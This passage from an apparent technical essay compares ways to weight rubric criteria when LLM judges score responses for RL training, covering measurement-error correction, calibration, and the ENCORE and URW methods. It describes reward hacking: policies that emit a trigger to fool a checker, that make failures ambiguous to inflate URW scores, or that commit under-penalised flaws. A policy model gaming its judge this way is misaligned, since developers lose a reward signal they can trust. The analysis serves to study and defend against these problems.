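A refresh has to use newly written responses, and it requires more human checks as the judge gets worse. In the "cites a source" example, people would need to check about 28 true and 28 false cases before training to estimate J with a standard error of 10% of its value. At a weight of 2, after J has fallen to 0.53, they would need about 92 of each, and at a weight of 4, about 635 of each.

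Developers can focus these labels where exploitation is likely by sampling more heavily from responses that the judge newly credits on criteria with large weights, as long as every other response keeps a known chance of selection. Labeling groups of responses to the same prompt is especially useful because GRPO learns only from differences within a group.

Refitting the weights also takes new human preferences. Naive weights must be refitted more often because they change with the attenuation factor. Corrected weights estimate how much people care about each criterion, so they should stay accurate for longer, provided that people's preferences still fit a weighted sum on the new responses.

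Periodic checks can also be used directly in training. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker once every 10 steps, runs that would have plateaued mostly recovered. Preventing collapse required using it every other step, and in most cases the models still produced the trigger alongside correct reasoning. At 256 responses per step for 500 steps, those schedules need 12,800 and 64,000 trusted verdicts respectively, far more than most human labeling budgets allow. A stronger judge could supply the verdicts while people check a sample of them.

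Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to pay for new labels that needs no judge. They have the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measure how much less likely those answers become when the criteria are removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the measure tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's scores did. The training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of every run, even in the two where the panel's scores had already peaked.

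## Whether to correct a weight or discount an unreliable criterion

If a developer learns that the judge is unreliable on one criterion, correcting for measurement error usually means increasing that criterion's weight, because the judge's errors have shrunk the fitted one. Several recent methods instead reduce the weight, so that doubtful verdicts count for less. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026), for example, multiplies each criterion's average by a fixed reliability when it computes diagnostic scores. A corrected weight estimates how much people care about a property, while a discounted weight also reflects how much the judge's verdict reveals about that property.

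### The case for leaving the fitted weight alone

Least squares on the judge's answers finds the weights that best predict people's ratings from those answers. If the same judge will score similar responses, no other weights on the same answers predict better in large samples.

In the earlier example, a 0.90/0.90 judge checks for a flaw that occurs in 5% of responses and lowers the rating by 2 points. Only 32% of flagged responses have the flaw, compared with 0.6% of unflagged responses. A flag therefore lowers the expected rating by 2 × (0.321 − 0.006), or about 0.63 points, which is the naive weight. If the developer subtracts 2 points for every flag, 68% of flagged responses lose 2 points for a flaw they don't have.

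At a weight of 2, the excess penalty is so large that including the criterion predicts the true penalty less accurately than leaving it out. With the best constant added in each case, the mean squared error is 0.37 at a weight of 2, 0.19 without the criterion, and 0.14 at a weight of 0.63.

Statisticians have already debated whether to correct for measurement error when the goal is prediction. *MEBoost* (2017), on selecting variables measured with error, reports Buonaccorsi's argument against correction, that future predictions will use the error-prone measurements too. That argument holds for simple regression in large samples, but *MEBoost* also has to choose which variables to include, and in its simulations correction reduced prediction error even on error-prone data. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) similarly found that, for rules that assign treatments to patients,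 corrected methods were more accurate than uncorrected ones on average and about equal to them in the worst case.

Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, accept that regressing the outcome directly on the error-prone measurement is valid. But they object that this ignores what is known about how the outcome depends on the true value, and using that knowledge substantially improved predictions in their experiments. It adds little when the measurement is a single yes/no verdict, because the regression already fits a separate average to each answer. It can help more with graded scores or several interacting criteria.

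*JudgeProfile*'s gains from reweighting judges' attribute answers were also in prediction, and achieving them did not require estimating what true labels would have given.

### When the true weight matters

A developer may publish the weights as a statement of priorities, or use them to check whether the reward matches a written policy. *RUBAS* (2026), a reward for training safe agents, uses weights to set the importance of each criterion and gives a penalty score when a non-negotiable one is broken. A naive weight of 0.63 would misstate how much people mind the flaw. Naive weights can also distort comparisons between categories. In an earlier example, people cared equally about a criterion in two categories, but its naive weights were 1.8 and 1.0 because the judge was less accurate in the second.

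The naive weight also depends on the judge staying the same. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated medical prediction models whose inputs were measured more or less precisely after fitting. They report a calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are as spread out as they should be, below 1 when they are too extreme, and above 1 when they are too cautious. When only the amount of random error changed, the results were:

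| Measurement after fitting | Calibration slope | Ability to separate cases (c-statistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Less precise | 0.38 | fell from 0.75 to 0.66 |
| Equally precise | 1.00 | stayed at 0.70 |
| More precise | 3.11 | rose from 0.66 to 0.75 |

The last row corresponds to upgrading the judge. Rankings improve, but the old weights are too small. If a new judge has sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, 84% of its flags are right and each is worth 1.68 points, while the old weight still deducts only 0.63. Luijken and colleagues used continuous measurements, so their slopes illustrate the direction of the change for a yes/no judge but not its size.

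When the judge changes, a developer can refit the weight without new human labels by running the new judge over the old preference data. This doesn't help when the responses change. Suppose the reward is applied to a set of adversarial prompts where half of the responses have the flaw. A flag from the original judge is worth 1.6 points there, but refitting the naive weight would require new human preferences on the new responses.

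### A true weight times a probability

The two prescriptions can be combined. The developer keeps the corrected weight and multiplies it by the calibrated probability that the criterion is truly met:

contribution to the reward = w × P(criterion truly met | judge's answer)

These are the same probabilities that regression calibration puts in place of the judge's answers. If the probability is p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no, the contribution is

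w × p₀ + w × (p₁ − p₀) × (judge's answer, 1 or 0)

The first term is the same for every response and cancels in any comparison. In the second, p₁ − p₀ is the attenuation factor for single responses, so w × (p₁ − p₀) is the naive weight (0.63 in the example). On the original data, the combined reward and the naive reward rank all responses identically. (For pairs, the probabilities have to take both responses into account, and in a Bradley-Terry fit the match is only approximate.)

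The advantage is that the two parts can change separately. For a new judge, the developer measures its error rates on the existing human labels and recomputes

p₁ = prevalence × sensitivity / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

The weight stays at 2. For the adversarial prompts, raising the prevalence to 50% moves p₁ from 0.32 to 0.90 and p₀ from 0.006 to 0.10, which gives the correct 1.6 points without new preferences. Jiang and Ma make the more general point that prediction requires the distribution of the true values (here, the prevalence) even when the error model is fully known.

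The probabilities have to be calibrated. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) treats its judge's score for each criterion as the probability that the event described by that criterion occurred. If the judge in the example reported 0.9 for every flag, its scores would overstate that probability by almost a factor of three.

Calibration also transfers poorly. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct, fitted an adjustment to those probabilities on one kind of task, and applied it to another. It did harm in 34% of transfers. An adjustment fitted to only 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%, though it was also simpler. They prove that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabeled data alone. Sixteen labels would be far too few for a flaw that occurs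 in 5% of responses, since on average fewer than one of the 16 labeled responses would have it.

Correcting a weight with error rates borrowed from another study can be worse than leaving it uncorrected. *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* (2026) identifies conditions under which a correction based on an outside study leaves more bias than no correction.

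The combined reward can also repeat the naive reward's mistakes. In the apology example, misjudged refusals gave apologies a spurious weight of 0.36. Full calibration sets the apology weight to zero, but it raises the estimated probability of a real refusal by 18 percentage points when the response apologizes, so an apology still adds 2 × 0.18 = 0.36 to the reward. When the reward will train a policy, it is better to calibrate on the refusal verdict alone and keep the corrected weight of zero for apologies. An apology then adds nothing, and a real refusal raises the expected reward by 1.40 instead of 1.27, though predictions on the original data get slightly worse.

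### ENCORE: less weight for spread-out scores

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, discount criteria without human labels for them. They had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate about 70,000 pairs of responses from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, and computed the entropy of each rule's scores. Entropy is low when nearly all responses get the same score and high when scores are spread evenly. Across the ten rules, entropy had a correlation of −0.93 with how often a rule's scores favored the response people preferred. ENCORE therefore sets

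weight of rule k = exp(−entropy of rule k / τ) / (sum of the same term over all rules)

with τ = 2 by default. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce the ratings, then compared ways of weighting them on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer.

| Weights | Accuracy, all safety subsets | Accuracy, Do Not Answer subset |
|---|---|---|
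| ENCORE | 88.5% | 91.9% |
| Learned gating network | 86.0% | 77.2% |
| Equal | 85.5% | 79.4% |
| Random | 84.2% | 81.6% |
| One random rule | 76.4% | 66.4% |

A reward model with a single overall score reached 82.7%, and Claude 3.5 reached 81.6% when judging directly. Most of ENCORE's lead over equal weights comes from the Do Not Answer subset. On the other four subsets, the two differ by at most 2 points.

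A test with a second base model gave 83.1% for ENCORE and 77.7% for equal weights. However, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), the longer version of the paper, lists the same scores on all five subsets for a different variant on the first base model, where they average 87.3%. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

### Conformal weighting: less weight for unstable verdicts

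*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discounts individual verdicts instead of whole criteria. Its method, Uncertainty-aware Rubric Weighting (URW), puts each yes/no question to the judge in six paraphrases and takes the majority answer. For about 2,000 judgments with known labels, the method records the distance between the average vote and the correct answer. The weight of a new verdict is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the distance between its own average vote and its majority answer, with a small adjustment for sample size. This weight is a conformal p-value, a rank-based measure that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

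A unanimous vote has distance zero, so its weight is always 1. If 80% of the labeled judgments were unanimous and correct, a 5–1 vote gets a weight of about 0.2. URW then divides each weight by the total for that response.

Pan and colleagues tested URW with three current judges on five preference benchmarks. It beat equal weights in all 15 combinations of judge and benchmark, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points (4.7 on average). It also beat four other ways of using uncertainty, including weighting by repeated samples at a higher temperature. The closest method overall was Mondrian-SCP, which drops uncertain verdicts using a separate cutoff for each level of agreement. URW beat it by about 2 points on average.

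In reinforcement learning the differences were larger. Each policy trained for 150 steps on the same 2,000 prompts.

| Policy and test | Equal weights | Mondrian-SCP | URW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, Arena-Hard win rate | 61.9% | 69.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B, GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 55.1% | 62.6% | 65.7% |
| GLM 4 9B, Arena-Hard win rate | 30.0% | 42.4% | 48.7% |
| GLM 4 9B, GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 33.3% | 43.4% | 50.0% |

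These results support discounting over treating all criteria alike. They provide little evidence about correction, because none of the baselines used weights that reflect how much people care about each criterion. Some of the benchmark gain may also come from breaking ties, which earned half credit and are common when a few equally weighted yes/no verdicts make up the score. The choice of criteria mattered far more than their weights. On RubricBench, replacing human-written criteria with generated ones lowered the three judges' scores by 25 to 28 points under equal weights, while URW raised scores by 1 to 3 points with either set.

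During training, URW's normalization can reward a policy for making its failures harder to recognize. Suppose a response clearly meets four of five criteria and clearly fails the fifth. Its score is 4/5, or 0.80. If the failure is instead ambiguous enough to split the judge's votes 5–1, the failed criterion's weight drops to 0.2 and the score rises to 4/4.2, or 0.95.

### Confident mistakes and rare criteria

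Entropy measures how spread out a judge's scores are, not whether they are right. If half of responses have a property, a judge that identifies it perfectly has the highest entropy possible for yes/no answers. A judge that flags 5% of responses at random has low entropy and a J of zero. With natural logarithms, ENCORE would give the random judge a weight 28% larger than the perfect judge's.

Li and colleagues support their method with a theorem, but they define a "maximally entropic" rule as one that doesn't score better responses higher. The proof therefore shows that uninformative rules get almost no weight in a Bradley-Terry fit, which is true whatever their entropy. The observed correlation is stronger evidence. It held with 20 rules (−0.89) and with a smaller rater, though all these tests used Llama models and two related safety datasets. The correlation is also based on how well each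 rule agrees with people's overall choice, so a rule can score badly because people care little about it, even if the judge applies it perfectly.

URW's agreement between paraphrases is closer to a measure of error, and URW uses labeled judgments to tie that agreement to actual mistakes. But a judge that is wrong in all six phrasings still gets the full weight of 1. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee limits how often a correct verdict gets a low weight but does not cover incorrect verdicts.

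Such mistakes can be common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 sampled answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Agreement among a model's own answers predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and answering hard questions is a different task from checking a criterion, so the 48% is not an estimate for judges. However, consistency also made error rates look much too low in Zhang and Martinez's tests of judges.

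Discounting criteria that judges score inconsistently also changes what the reward measures. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges agreed fairly well across languages on visible properties, such as whether a response refuses a violent request, but poorly on cultural sensitivity. Discounting by consistency would therefore shift weight toward visible properties and away from cultural sensitivity, regardless of how much people care about each.

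The rarest criteria can matter most. Suppose people take 10 points off for a flaw that occurs in 1% of responses. With the 0.90/0.90 judge, only 8% of flags are right, and the naive weight is 0.82. Having the flaw then lowers a response's expected reward by 0.82 × 0.80, or 0.66 points. A policy that gains 1.2 points of helpfulness from the flaw therefore earns a higher reward, despite the 10 points people would take off.

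### Prediction against incentive

The best reply to the prediction argument is that a reward used in training determines what the policy gains by changing its responses, as well as estimating the quality of finished ones. In the 5% example, committing the flaw lowers the reward by an average of 0.50 points under the naive weight and 1.60 under the corrected one. Random false alarms cancel on average when clean responses are compared, so they only add noise. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that such noise, if independent, also averages out across criteria. With ten equally weighted criteria, tripling one weight raises the noise in the normalized score only as much as cutting the list to eight would.

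This objection also applies to the combined reward. Suppose the flaw again adds 1.2 points of helpfulness, and the developer keeps updating the probabilities while the judge's error rates stay fixed. At 5% prevalence the penalty for the flaw is 0.50 points, so the policy commits it more often. As the flaw becomes more common, flags become more credible and the penalty rises, reaching 1.2 points when about 30% of responses have the flaw. Above that rate the policy earns more by committing it less, so the rate settles near 30%. With true labels the penalty would be 2 points from the start, so committing the flaw would never raise the reward.

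A good argument for smaller weights is that false alarms are seldom random. Suppose the judge flags any response that quotes an insult, and quoting one is worth 1 point to users who ask what it means. The policy keeps quoting at a weight of 0.63 but stops at a weight of 2, so users lose something they wanted. If the judge can give undeserved credit, a larger weight also increases the reward for fooling it, as the training examples showed. A corrected weight estimated from a few hundred labels may also be further from the true weight than the naive one.

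The naive or combined reward is therefore the better option for choosing among finished responses, and the combined one is easier to keep current. For training, the choice depends on whether it is worse to let flaws through with a small weight or to lose harmless content with a large one. People can estimate both effects by checking a sample of flagged and unflagged responses from policies trained with each weight.

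Improving the judge on the unreliable criterion reduces both problems. Suppose a second judge, also 0.90/0.90, errs independently of the first and checks only the 14% of responses that the first one flags, and the reward counts a flaw only when both agree. J stays at 0.80, but the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%. Of the remaining flags, 81% are right, and the naive weight rises from 0.63 to 1.60, close to the true 2. If the second judge tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, the gain is smaller, so people should check some of the responses that both judges flag.
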